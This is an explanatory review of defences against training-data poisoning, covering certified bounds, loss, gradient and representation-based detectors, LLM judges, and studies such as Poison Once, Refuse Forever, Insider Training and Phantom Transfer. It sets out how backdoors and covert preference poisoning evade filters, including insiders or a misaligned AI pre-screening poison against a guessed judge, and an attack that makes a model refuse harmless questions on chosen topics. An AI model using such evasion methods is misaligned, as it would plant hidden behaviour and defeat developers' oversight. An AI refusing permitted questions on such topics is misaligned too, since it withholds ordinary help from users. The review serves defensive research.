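U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × the highest loss of θ on any point in F

No permitted attack can raise the total training loss of θ, divided by n, above U(θ), because the worst the attacker can do is put all εn points where θ has the highest loss. The developer trains the model with the lowest training loss, so that model's loss can't be higher than θ's. Since losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone can't be higher than U(θ). Every choice of θ therefore gives a valid ceiling, and the lowest is the most informative.

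To find the upper bound, the team repeatedly picked the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusted the model to reduce U(θ). The points picked this way also form an attack, and the loss after training on them is a lower bound on the loss the best attack could cause. For the loss functions they studied, the gap between the two bounds shrinks as the dataset grows. On the two image datasets, the bounds were nearly equal.

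MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish. The table gives the highest test error that the team's attacks produced. The last column is for a realistic developer, who has to estimate the centroids from data that includes the poison.

| Dataset | Numbers per example | Poison added | Error without poison | Error, true centroids | Error, estimated centroids |
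|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 784 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% | not reported |

With the true centroids, the defence worked on both image datasets. Even with 30% poison, a much larger share than most attackers could manage, the error was certified to be at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish.

On IMDB, the attack succeeded with a tenth as much poisoned data, although the detectors knew the true centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many words that are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Genuine reviews vary in these words, so the distance threshold has to be loose enough to admit them. An attacker can then use all of the permitted distance on the words that are relevant. The centroids of positive and negative reviews are also close together, which makes the slab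 score less informative.

The last column of the table shows what the attacker gains when the centroids are computed from the poisoned data. At a dose of 30%, if all the poison has one label and the classes are equal in size, the poison makes up 37.5% of its class and moves that class's centroid more than a third of the way towards itself. This turns the line between the two centroids, and the slab with it, so points that the true slab would have excluded now fall inside. At doses of up to 5%, the centroids moved too little for this to work, and the team could still certify that both image datasets were safe.

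The certificates depend on several assumptions:

- The model's loss on clean training data is close to its loss on new data. This requires a large dataset and a model that doesn't overfit.
- Removing unusual clean examples has little effect on the model. The paper mentions thresholds that remove 30% of the data, so this needs checking for each dataset.
- The loss function is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck in a poor solution when a better one exists. Neural networks don't meet this condition.
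- The attacker can add examples but can't change existing ones.

Computing a ceiling also requires a clean copy of the data, which a developer who suspects poisoning doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the method for comparing defences at the design stage and don't claim it guarantees the safety of a deployed system. The IMDB result is probably more relevant to language models, because text has a very large number of features, most of them irrelevant to any one task.

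### Small changes aimed at one mistake

In a targeted attack, poisoned samples can look almost the same as clean ones. An attacker might alter a few hundred training images so slightly that nobody notices, keep their correct labels, and still make the trained model misclassify one chosen picture. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* describes such poison as difficult for sanitisation to detect. It also notes that malicious samples with similar input representations often produce very different gradients. An example's gradient is the direction and strength with which training on it would push the model's parameters.

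Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied attacks of this kind on neural networks that classify small photographs. They searched for the smallest subset of 500 poisoned images that could make an attack succeed on its own. The attack needed only about 8% of the images, or 40, when the network learned from scratch, compared with about 90% when the developer started from a pre-trained network and trained only its last layer.

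These effective images didn't have unusually high loss. Dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest network confidence mostly removed clean images and left enough effective poison for the attack to work. The training-loss detector's assumption therefore failed, even though nobody had designed the poison to evade the detector.

The effective images did stand out in their gradients. Each attack alters ordinary images until their gradients resemble that of the target with the wrong label. During training, the gradient of an effective image moves away from those of the rest of its class and, because each image starts from a different place, from those of the other effective images. Each of these gradients is isolated after a few epochs (passes through the training data), before the attack has taken hold.

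Yang and colleagues used this in a defence called EPIC, which repeats the following steps during training:

1. Compute the gradient of every example in a class.
2. Choose a set of central examples so that every other example is close to at least one of them.
3. Assign each example to its closest central example.
4. Drop any central example to which nothing else has been assigned.

EPIC made several leading attacks ineffective with only a slight loss of accuracy, and it ran 6.9 times as fast as the strongest earlier defence. Like the nearest-neighbour detector, it removes outliers, but it identifies them among the gradients instead of the inputs.

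The attacks EPIC defeated predate it, so they were not built to evade it. An adaptive attacker would try to group the effective images together in gradient space, the same trick that defeats the nearest-neighbour detector. Yang and colleagues' explanation suggests that this is hard when the attacker can only change each image slightly. An attacker who writes poisoned documents from scratch has no such restriction and could write many with similar effects on the model. EPIC's success on photographs is therefore weak evidence that it would protect a language model. Comparing gradients for billions of documents would also take a lot of computation.

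### Training loss in language models

Of the five detectors, training loss is the easiest to apply to language models. The centroid and slab detectors need labeled examples, and web text has no labels. Training loss is available for any document, and developers compute it during training anyway. For a language model, the average loss per token is the logarithm of the perplexity, so a loss filter is in effect a perplexity filter that uses the model being trained.

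Such a filter should have a good chance of catching poison like the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents, which would keep a high loss because no model can learn to predict them. When the model can learn the poison, the filter relies on timing. Wan and colleagues, who proposed the filter for fine-tuning data, expected a model to learn its ordinary tasks much faster than the poison, so poisoned examples should still have a high loss when most clean ones no longer do.

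*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes an attack for which this expectation was wrong. The attack trains a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic, such as lawyers or the Democratic Party, and to answer everything else normally. The poisoned examples pair ordinary questions with polite refusals. With 2% of its fine-tuning data poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused 68% of questions on the chosen topics.

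To test the loss filter, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and then removed the half of the data with the highest loss. The filter removed 48 of the 100 poisoned examples (a true positive rate of 48%) and 4,952 of the 9,900 clean ones (a false positive rate of 50%). Removing examples at random would have worked about as well. The share of poisoned examples in the remaining data rose from 1% to 1.04%.

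The 52 poisoned examples that remained could still do harm. In another experiment, the team restricted the refusals to a narrow subject, such as the Democratic Party's healthcare policy. Poisoning 0.2% of the training data then made two models refuse 73% and 76% of the relevant questions.

Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that the refusals had a low loss because the model's developers had already trained it to refuse dangerous requests, so the poisoned examples only had to extend a familiar response to new questions. If so, an attacker could evade a loss filter by choosing a behaviour that the model already has, without any optimisation. The poisoned answers also start with similar apologies, so a model that has learned a few of them should predict the rest more easily. That would be a version of placing poisoned points together, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also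 covers only one kind of poison at one dose, so it doesn't show that loss filters fail against language-model poison in general.

A related proposal is to drop the examples that a model forgets most during further fine-tuning. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that this would fail too, because the refusals outlast such training. After 150 epochs on 1,000 examples about cricket, a poisoned model still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party and 27% of those about men. But similar models had refused about 90% of questions on the chosen topics before the extra training, so they had forgotten much of the behaviour. The filter depends on whether models forget poisoned examples faster than clean ones, which the paper does not report.

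Filtering the training data is a side question in this work. In the main scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a large model behaves, and uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads the adapter gets the weights but not the training examples, so they have no data to filter. They can inspect the weights, and the team tested PEFTGuard, a detector that does this. It classified all ten of their poisoned adapters as benign, even though the team had added similar adapters with different refusal topics to its training set. It did flag adapters with more familiar kinds of poison.

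## Looking for poison in a model's internal representations

A neural network converts each input into a series of lists of numbers, called activations or internal representations, and computes its answer from the last list. When a model has trained on poisoned data, these numbers can reveal poisoned samples that look ordinary as images or text. Developers usually have to train a model on the untrusted data first, which installs any backdoor the data contains. They then look for samples that the model represents differently from others with the same label.

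Searching a model's internal representations for poison only works if poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups there, an assumption known as latent separability. Most of the evidence for and against this assumption comes from image classifiers, where every training example has one label from a fixed list.

### Why poisoned samples cluster

Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a sticky note on them to a training set and labels them "speed limit". The trained model gives the same answer for these photographs as for genuine speed limit signs, but for different reasons. It recognises the genuine signs by their usual features, and the poisoned ones by the note and the features of a stop sign. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to be visible in the activations.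 They turned the idea into a detector with five steps:

1. Train the model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort the examples by label and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the examples with each label into two groups using k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
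5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two groups even when a class is clean, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The most reliable test in Chen and colleagues' experiments was to retrain the model without the suspicious group, then use the new model to classify that group. If the new model classifies most of these "speed limit" signs as stop signs, the group is probably poisoned.

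Comparing the sizes of the two groups takes less computation. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split about 85/15. But a class with 30% poison split 71/29, which is hard to tell from an uneven clean class.

With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the detector depends on what the network has learned. The team also added an invented signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, and activation clustering found all of them. It also worked when the team merged three digits into one class, which shows that natural variety within a class doesn't necessarily make it fail.

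Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their detector but called for more work on the question. They tested it at high doses, with at least 10% of a class poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* reports that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, can leave the clean and poisoned groups poorly separated.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction that separates the poison, instead of two clusters. For each label, their method averages the representations R(x_i) of all the examples and subtracts this average, R̄, from each one. It then finds the top singular direction v, the direction of length one along which the centred representations vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

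τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples the developer expects, so the developer has to guess how much poison there is.

An attacker can defeat the singular-value residual from the previous section by grouping poisoned points until they create a main direction of their own, but those points then have high spectral scores.

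The method provably works if the average clean and poisoned representations are far enough apart. If σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class, the guarantee requires the squared distance between the averages to be at least 6σ²/ε. That is a distance of about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ when 1% is. The condition is stricter than necessary, so the method may also work at shorter distances, but rarer poison is harder to detect.

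Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. When they added 500 poisoned images to one class, filtering left at most seven in their main tests and 23 in one test with a different type of network. When they added 250 in the main tests, filtering usually left no more than a few, but it left 57 in the worst case. The model retrained after that worst case responded to the trigger on only 2% of test images, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The method failed when applied to raw pixels, where the signal was too weak.

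### A worked example in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example is enough to show when the spectral score works, though real representations have dozens or thousands of dimensions. Suppose a class contains 36 clean examples, nine at each of the points (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). An attacker adds four poisoned samples, all at (0, 20), and the developer correctly guesses that there are four.

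The average of all 40 points is (0, 2). After the developer subtracts it from each point, the squared horizontal coordinates add up to 144 and the squared vertical ones to 1,476, so the top direction is vertical. Each poisoned sample scores 18² = 324, while no clean example scores more than 9. The developer removes the six highest-scoring points, which include all four poisoned samples.

If the poisoned samples are at (0, 3) instead, the average is (0, 0.3). The squared horizontal offsets still add up to 144, but the squared vertical offsets add up to only 68.4, so the top direction is horizontal. The poisoned samples have no horizontal offset and score 0, while every clean example scores 4, so the developer removes six clean examples and no poisoned ones.

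Something similar seems to have happened in a real test. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images the model represents much like clean ones. The researchers specified which class was poisoned and ran the spectral detector on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The detector flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of these were poisoned. Choosing 135 images at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones.

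### SPECTRE

In the second example, the four points at (0, 3) are easy to see on a plot because they sit above all the clean ones. The spectral score misses them because the clean data varies more in the horizontal direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by estimating the average and spread of the clean data, then rescaling the representations so that clean data would vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. The developer doesn't know which samples are clean, so SPECTRE makes these estimates with robust statistics, methods that a small number of bad points can't distort much.

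In the example, whitening halves the horizontal coordinates. Their squares then add up to 36, less than the 68.4 for the vertical coordinates, so the top direction becomes vertical. The table compares the highest scores before and after whitening, assuming the developer estimates the clean spread perfectly.

| Position of the poison | Poison, before | Clean, before | Poison, after | Clean, after |
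|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 20) | 324 | 9 | 324 | 9 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 4 | 7.29 | 1.69 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

Whitening exposes the poison at (0, 3) but not at (0, 1), where its vertical position matches that of half the clean examples. To evade SPECTRE, an attacker therefore has to make the model represent poisoned samples much like clean ones. This is difficult because the developer trains the model, and the attacker can influence it only through the data.

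### Weakening the tie between trigger and label

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that an attacker can hide poison among clean representations by altering only a small part of the training data. The developer then trains a model on that data from scratch. Earlier attacks that achieved this mostly required control over the training itself.

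The team started from two explanations of why poisoned samples separate from clean ones. First, to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the model has to learn a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. Second, training doesn't push the model to connect that signal with the features it uses for ordinary signs. An ordinary attack encourages both effects because the trigger always comes with the attacker's label.

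Qi and colleagues weakened that tie. Some of their training samples contained the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the model had to combine the trigger with ordinary features to classify them. This also made the backdoor less reliable. To compensate, the team used weaker and more varied triggers in training than in the attack.

They tested four detectors on CIFAR-10, including SCAn, a 2021 method that tests statistically whether a class contains two groups. Each attack used 150 mislabelled samples, or 0.3% of the training set. The table gives the true positive rate for these samples, averaged over three runs. The blended trigger is a faint image laid over the whole picture, and the patch triggers cover a small area. The ordinary and adaptive versions use the same triggers.

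| Detector | Blended, ordinary | Blended, adaptive | Patches, ordinary | Patches, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 94.7% | 0% |

The SPECTRE results are the clearest evidence that the adaptation worked, because SPECTRE caught nearly all the poison in the ordinary attacks while removing only 0.2% of the clean images. Activation clustering missed even the ordinary versions, so its zeros can't show whether the adaptation worked. It probably missed them because there were too few poisoned samples. When the team doubled the number to 300, activation clustering caught 85.3% of the ordinary blended poison.

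Spectral signatures removed about 4.5% of clean images in the adaptive tests. The detector removes 225 images from every class, including the nine that contain no mislabelled samples, so it discards 2,250 images to find at most 150. Removing that many at random would catch about 4.5% of the poison. The detector did two to three times better against the adaptive attacks, but still caught only 10% to 13% of the poison.

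Evading the detectors made the attacks less effective. On CIFAR-10, the blended attack's success rate before any filtering fell from 89% to 76.5%, while the patch attack's fell only from 100% to 98.8%. The attacker still gained overall, because after filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the adaptive blended attack worked 69% of the time and the ordinary one 5.7%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the blended attack lost more of its effectiveness. Its success rate without filtering fell from 93.1% to 60.8%, though SPECTRE's true positive rate against it also fell, from 100% to zero.

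The results were less clear on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Spectral signatures caught 43% of the adaptive blended poison and 74% of the adaptive patch poison, but also removed 18% and 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE missed even the ordinary blended attack on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, switching to a different type of network, VGG-16, allowed spectral signatures to catch more than half of the poison in both adaptive attacks.

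The adaptive attacks also hide poison less well when the attacker uses too much of it. With 1,000 mislabelled samples, the trigger became so common that the model learned a strong signal for it anyway, and the detectors became much more effective. Using less poison in the ordinary attack wasn't enough to evade detection. SPECTRE still caught 84% of the blended samples when there were only 50.

Poisoned and clean samples still differed in the model's representations, though much less than in ordinary attacks. Qi and colleagues showed this by using their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to draw the best straight boundary between the two groups. Detectors without that knowledge couldn't find the difference. The researchers leave open whether an attacker could remove it completely by altering only the data. A later section considers the related argument that a trigger is just another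 feature, with nothing in the data to mark it as malicious.

### Retraining the model to expose the poison

All the detectors so far rely on the poison standing out in a model trained in the usual way. In a second paper, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue that this wastes the developer's main advantage, which is control over training. A developer can train a separate model solely to expose the poison.

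Confusion training needs a small set of clean examples from a trusted source. The developer gives these examples random labels and trains a model on them together with the untrusted data, giving the random labels much more weight. Suppose the untrusted data includes poisoned images of stop signs with sticky notes on them, labelled "speed limit". In the trusted set, one clean stop sign might be relabelled "yield" and another "warning", so the model can't learn what a stop sign is and fails to fit most clean examples in the untrusted data. It can still learn that a sticky note means "speed limit", because none of the trusted examples contain notes. An untrusted sample is therefore suspicious if the model still predicts its given label.

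The developer discards this model afterwards and can train a different one on the cleaned data. The filtering model can also be much smaller than the final one, which saves computation.

The team reports that confusion training outperformed 14 earlier defences against 14 attacks on three image datasets and one malware dataset. The attacks included adaptive ones from the paper on latent separability. On CIFAR-10, the trusted set contained between 250 and 2,000 images. The trusted set must not contain the trigger, because random labels on trigger images would weaken the link that the method relies on. A developer could take new photographs for the set, but a company that buys all its data from one contractor may have no independent source.

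MeCa, the method in *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), needs no trusted set. It relies on the observation that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image are less likely to change a backdoored model's answer when the image is poisoned than when it is clean. The developer uses this to pick out a few samples that are almost certainly clean, makes the model unlearn them, and trains it further on the rest. The resulting model misclassifies clean samples but still recognises poisoned ones. In tests on eight attacks, including Qi and colleagues' two adaptive attacks, MeCa reduced the average attack success rate to nearly zero.

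These results show that attacks can defeat clustering and still fail against active detectors. Qi and colleagues designed their attacks to evade detectors based on latent separability, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who knows which active detector the developer uses. An attacker who knew the developer used confusion training might look for a backdoor that the model can't learn once the ordinary features have become useless. This could evade detection, but might also make the backdoor less reliable.

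*ASSET* (2023) describes another active detector, which optimises a model to separate clean samples from poisoned ones. It uses the result to work out how many samples to remove, since developers rarely know how much poison to expect. The paper compares it with seven other detectors, including SPECTRE and confusion training, on seven attacks, one of which poisoned only 0.05% of the data.

### Applying these methods to language models

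Researchers have also adapted spectral signatures to code models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same procedure: the developer trains a model, then scores the examples under each label separately. The attacks in its experiments succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

Web text has no labels, so a developer would have to group the documents some other way, and confusion training would need a substitute for random labels. The developer would also have to train a model on the whole corpus before cleaning it. That is practical for fine-tuning data but expensive for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, even with a small model.

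### Using other models' representations

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) filters image-text pairs without training on the untrusted data. It uses the representations of CLIP, an existing public model that places images and texts in a shared space, so it doesn't depend on how a backdoored model would separate poisoned pairs from clean ones.

Li and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can disguise individual samples, but the samples still have to push the model in the same direction often enough to teach it something. This should leave patterns across the dataset. Suppose an attacker captions photographs of many different things with the same phrase about a product. One of them shows a beach, and the ten most similar photographs in the dataset have captions about beaches. TraceGuard measures how well the caption fits in with its neighbours' captions:

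support = (1/k) × Σ cos(this caption, caption of neighbour j)

Here the sum covers the k = 10 nearest images, and cos is the cosine similarity between text representations. The product caption gets a low score. Its phrase also recurs across the dataset, and deleting it would make the caption more like its neighbours' captions. TraceGuard measures both effects and three other signs of disagreement between images and texts.

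TraceGuard then combines these measurements into five rankings and counts how many place each sample in the top 10%. To set how many samples to remove, it looks for a clear gap between the counts of the most suspicious samples and those of the rest. If suspicious samples share an unusual phrase, it can also remove other samples that contain it.

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard had an average true positive rate of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the best competing filter. In 13 configurations, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against models trained on the filtered data. One of those 13 is weak evidence because the attack succeeded only 0.02% of the time without a filter.

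A high true positive rate did not always stop the attack, because the few poisoned samples that remained were sometimes enough for it to work. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

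Li and colleagues also tested attackers with complete knowledge of TraceGuard. In one attack, BadCLIP++, changing both images and texts reduced TraceGuard's true positive rate to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate before any filtering from 87.4% to 8.1%. In another attack, varying only the wording reduced the true positive rate to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

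TraceGuard also missed the poison in BadCLIP++ at all four tested doses below 5% of the data. The results varied with the model that supplied the representations, and the filter didn't fully remove the poison when several attacks were present at once.

TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the samples from poison-free datasets with one source, and 20% from those with several. Li and colleagues warn that filtering could change the balance between sources, and that removing a sample does not prove its contributor meant harm.

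## Language models as reviewers of training data

The checks in earlier sections measure properties of each example, such as its length, its loss or its position among other examples. A language model can instead read an example and answer a question about it, such as whether the text promotes a product. It could therefore catch poison that is fluent and statistically ordinary, as long as the text contains some evidence of the poisoning.

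Reviewing training data with a language model takes at least one call per example. That is practical for a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, but hardly for the billions of documents in a pretraining corpus. The experiments in this section all concern data for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Judging, finding themes and paraphrasing

The simplest method is to have a language model, called a judge, assess one example at a time. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, asked a judge whether each example suited the task, answered the question, was safe, protected private information and respected the model's safeguards. A judge mostly applies the criteria in its instructions, so a faint bias towards one religion will probably pass if the instructions don't mention religion.

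A developer who doesn't know what to look for can have the judge search for themes first. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, did this in two stages:

1. The judge reads up to 1,000 random examples together. It writes a summary of what the poison, if any, seems designed to do and how to tell poisoned examples from clean ones.
2. The judge reads every example separately, with this summary in its instructions, and the developer removes the ones it flags.

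Reading many examples together can reveal a pattern that no single example shows. One answer that recommends a film about missionaries is unremarkable, but fifty in a sample of a thousand would be odd. The method depends heavily on the summary from the first stage, because if that summary is wrong, the judge checks every example for the wrong thing.

In paraphrasing, a model rewrites every answer in the dataset without trying to detect poisoned ones, and the developer trains on the new versions. The developer loses no clean examples, but rewriting may introduce errors into them. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages, nearly all the planted gibberish disappeared, but about two thirds of the planted preferences survived.

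A defence's results also depend on what the defender knows. Draganov and colleagues call a defence basic if the defender is watching for poison but knows nothing about the attack. An oracle defence is given a description of how the attack works and what it targets. A real defender would not have this description, so researchers use oracle defences to estimate the best result a real defender could hope for.

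### Poison that the judges caught

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their defences worked on older attacks. Besides the judges, they used a word-frequency filter, which compares the suspect dataset with a trusted one. For each word it computes

ratio = the word's share of all words in the suspect data ÷ its share in the trusted data

and then drops every example that contains a word with a ratio above a threshold. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

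The table gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate, on three datasets from earlier research.

| Poisoned dataset | Defence | Word frequency | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an unusual trigger word | Basic | 100%, 0% | 100%, 6% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Oracle | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0.07% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes | Oracle | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

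The basic judge found every example of the standard backdoor without any information about it. Its false positives (a 6% rate) were examples that lacked the trigger but were objectionable in other ways, so a developer might have wanted to remove them too. On the dataset about dishes, only the judge succeeded, and it had been given a description of the attack.

Judging training examples one at a time can fail because every example can be harmless by itself while the whole set teaches something harmful, as Davies and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks from that paper, which hide information in a simple code. A language model judge that was given the code in its instructions removed all 1,035 coded examples in each test and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. A defender who did not know the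 code would have a much harder task.

### Subliminal learning

In all these attacks, an informed reader could find the problem in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a case in which the text seems to contain nothing a reader could find. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on text written by a teacher model that had a particular preference. The student acquired the preference even though the text was unrelated to it. In the best-known example, a student trained on strings of numbers acquired its teacher's preference for owls.

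A judge that read those numbers would have no reason to object. But Draganov and colleagues report that the effect fell almost to zero when the teacher was GPT-4o and the students were Qwen models, a limit that would have reassured developers. One hypothesis is that the student must start from the same base model as the teacher, because the two then share accidental associations between unrelated words. If so, an attacker would need access to the developer's own base model.

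### An early test against an insider

An insider could have that access. In *Insider Training* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested attacks that an employee or a misaligned AI system could carry out from inside a company, knowing its defences. They did the work at LASR Labs, a London research programme on risks from advanced AI.

In the fine-tuning attack, a model instructed to be fond of either turkeys or the United Kingdom wrote 10,000 short answers. The team removed the obvious references and trained the same model on the rest. A second attack used reinforcement learning, in which a grading model rewarded praise of the target. The team planted prompts that invited the model being trained to talk about the target, so that the grader would have something to reward.

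The two-stage judge caught 4% of the poisoned fine-tuning examples about turkeys and 10% of those about the UK. Removing 10% of the examples at random would have done at least as well. None of the filters weakened the fine-tuning attacks.

The planted prompts were easier to find because some were visibly about the target. The judge caught 19% of the turkey prompts without flagging any clean ones. A semantic filter, which compares embeddings, caught 68% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. For prompts about the UK, no filter caught more than 23%. Filtering seemed to weaken the reinforcement-learning attacks, but in the UK tests removing data at random worked about as well, so the team could not rule out chance.

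*Insider Training* concludes that dataset-level defences can identify anomalous samples. The evidence for this is much stronger for reinforcement-learning prompts than for fine-tuning data. Clean samples can also be anomalous. The team calibrated its word-frequency filter to flag 10% of ordinary clean data, but the filter flagged 77.6% of a clean dataset of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse.

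### How Phantom Transfer works

Phantom Transfer, released in February 2026 and later revised, does not require the teacher and student to share a base model. The attacker's data appears to teach a model to answer briefly, but it also makes the model favour one of four arbitrarily chosen targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

The experiment had four steps:

1. A teacher model, either Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. It had instructions to be brief and to admire the target.
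2. A keyword filter with about 100 patterns per target removed answers with recognisable references.
3. A judge with an explanation of the attack scored each remaining answer three times for signs of sympathy with the target. The team discarded any answer that ever scored above zero.
4. The team fine-tuned four students on what was left: GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AI2.

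The researchers measured success by asking each student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country, and counting how often it named the target. Students trained on Gemma's poisoned answers named the target 51% of the time on average. Students trained on clean answers, which the teachers wrote without instructions to admire anything, named it 0.25% of the time.

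The attack didn't work for every target. GPT-4.1 failed to teach admiration for Stalin, possibly because it would not adopt the persona, and its students named him at most 2% of the time. Draganov and colleagues also tried 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma. Data favouring Marie Curie increased mentions of her by 38 to 58 percentage points, while data favouring Michael Jackson had no effect. An attacker would therefore need to test a chosen target before relying on it.

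### Detection rates on Phantom Transfer

The team ran the defences that had caught the older attacks on Gemma's poisoned answers. The table gives the true positive rates.

| Defence | UK | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 5.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Judge, basic | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Judge, oracle | 5.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |

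The word-frequency filters mostly reacted to irrelevant features such as the formatting of computer code. The oracle judge flagged answers with a faint connection to the target, such as one in the UK dataset that named tea as a liquid. The basic judge flagged things that look risky in any dataset, such as passwords and credit card numbers.

On a clean dataset, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%. The judge flagged a larger share of the clean data than of any poisoned dataset. It writes a new summary for each dataset, so the difference may come from chance variation in what it looked for. Either way, its flags didn't help identify poison.

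These rates are low partly because the team had already discarded, in step 3, everything that an informed judge found suspicious. The oracle judge was a similar model with similar instructions, so the text it read had already passed much the same test three times. The experiment represents a realistic adaptive attacker, since anyone who can guess which model a developer uses as a judge can run it first and keep only what passes. The table doesn't show how well a judge would do against an attacker who skipped that step.

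### Training on the filtered data

The team got better evidence by removing the flagged examples and training the students again. This would have stopped the attack if the poison were only in the few answers that a judge could still object to. The table shows how often the two OpenAI students named the target, with random removal of 10% of the examples for comparison.

| Student and target | Random removal | Oracle judge | Paraphrasing |
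|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Across all four students and four targets, the average was 56% after random removal and 48% after filtering by the oracle judge, so most of the effect survived in answers that an informed judge had not flagged. Readers of an earlier account of the work had pointed out that the datasets still contained hints, such as repeated use of "forging ahead" in the Stalin data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) argues from this result that such hints can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle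 judge removed anything that might be related to the target.

Individual cells in the table are unreliable because each comes from only one training run, so the averages are a better guide. For example, OLMo 2 named Stalin 2% of the time after training on the full Stalin dataset, but 35% of the time after training on the same data with a random tenth removed. Removing data at random should not make an attack stronger, so a gap of this size between single runs may be due to chance.

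By that standard, paraphrasing helped more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they describe the reductions from their strongest defences as marginal. It cut the average success rate from 56% to 36%, and success was lower than with random removal in 15 of the 16 combinations. For Reagan on GPT-4.1 Mini, success fell from 78% to 24%. The exception was the UK on the same student, where it rose from 36% to 52%.

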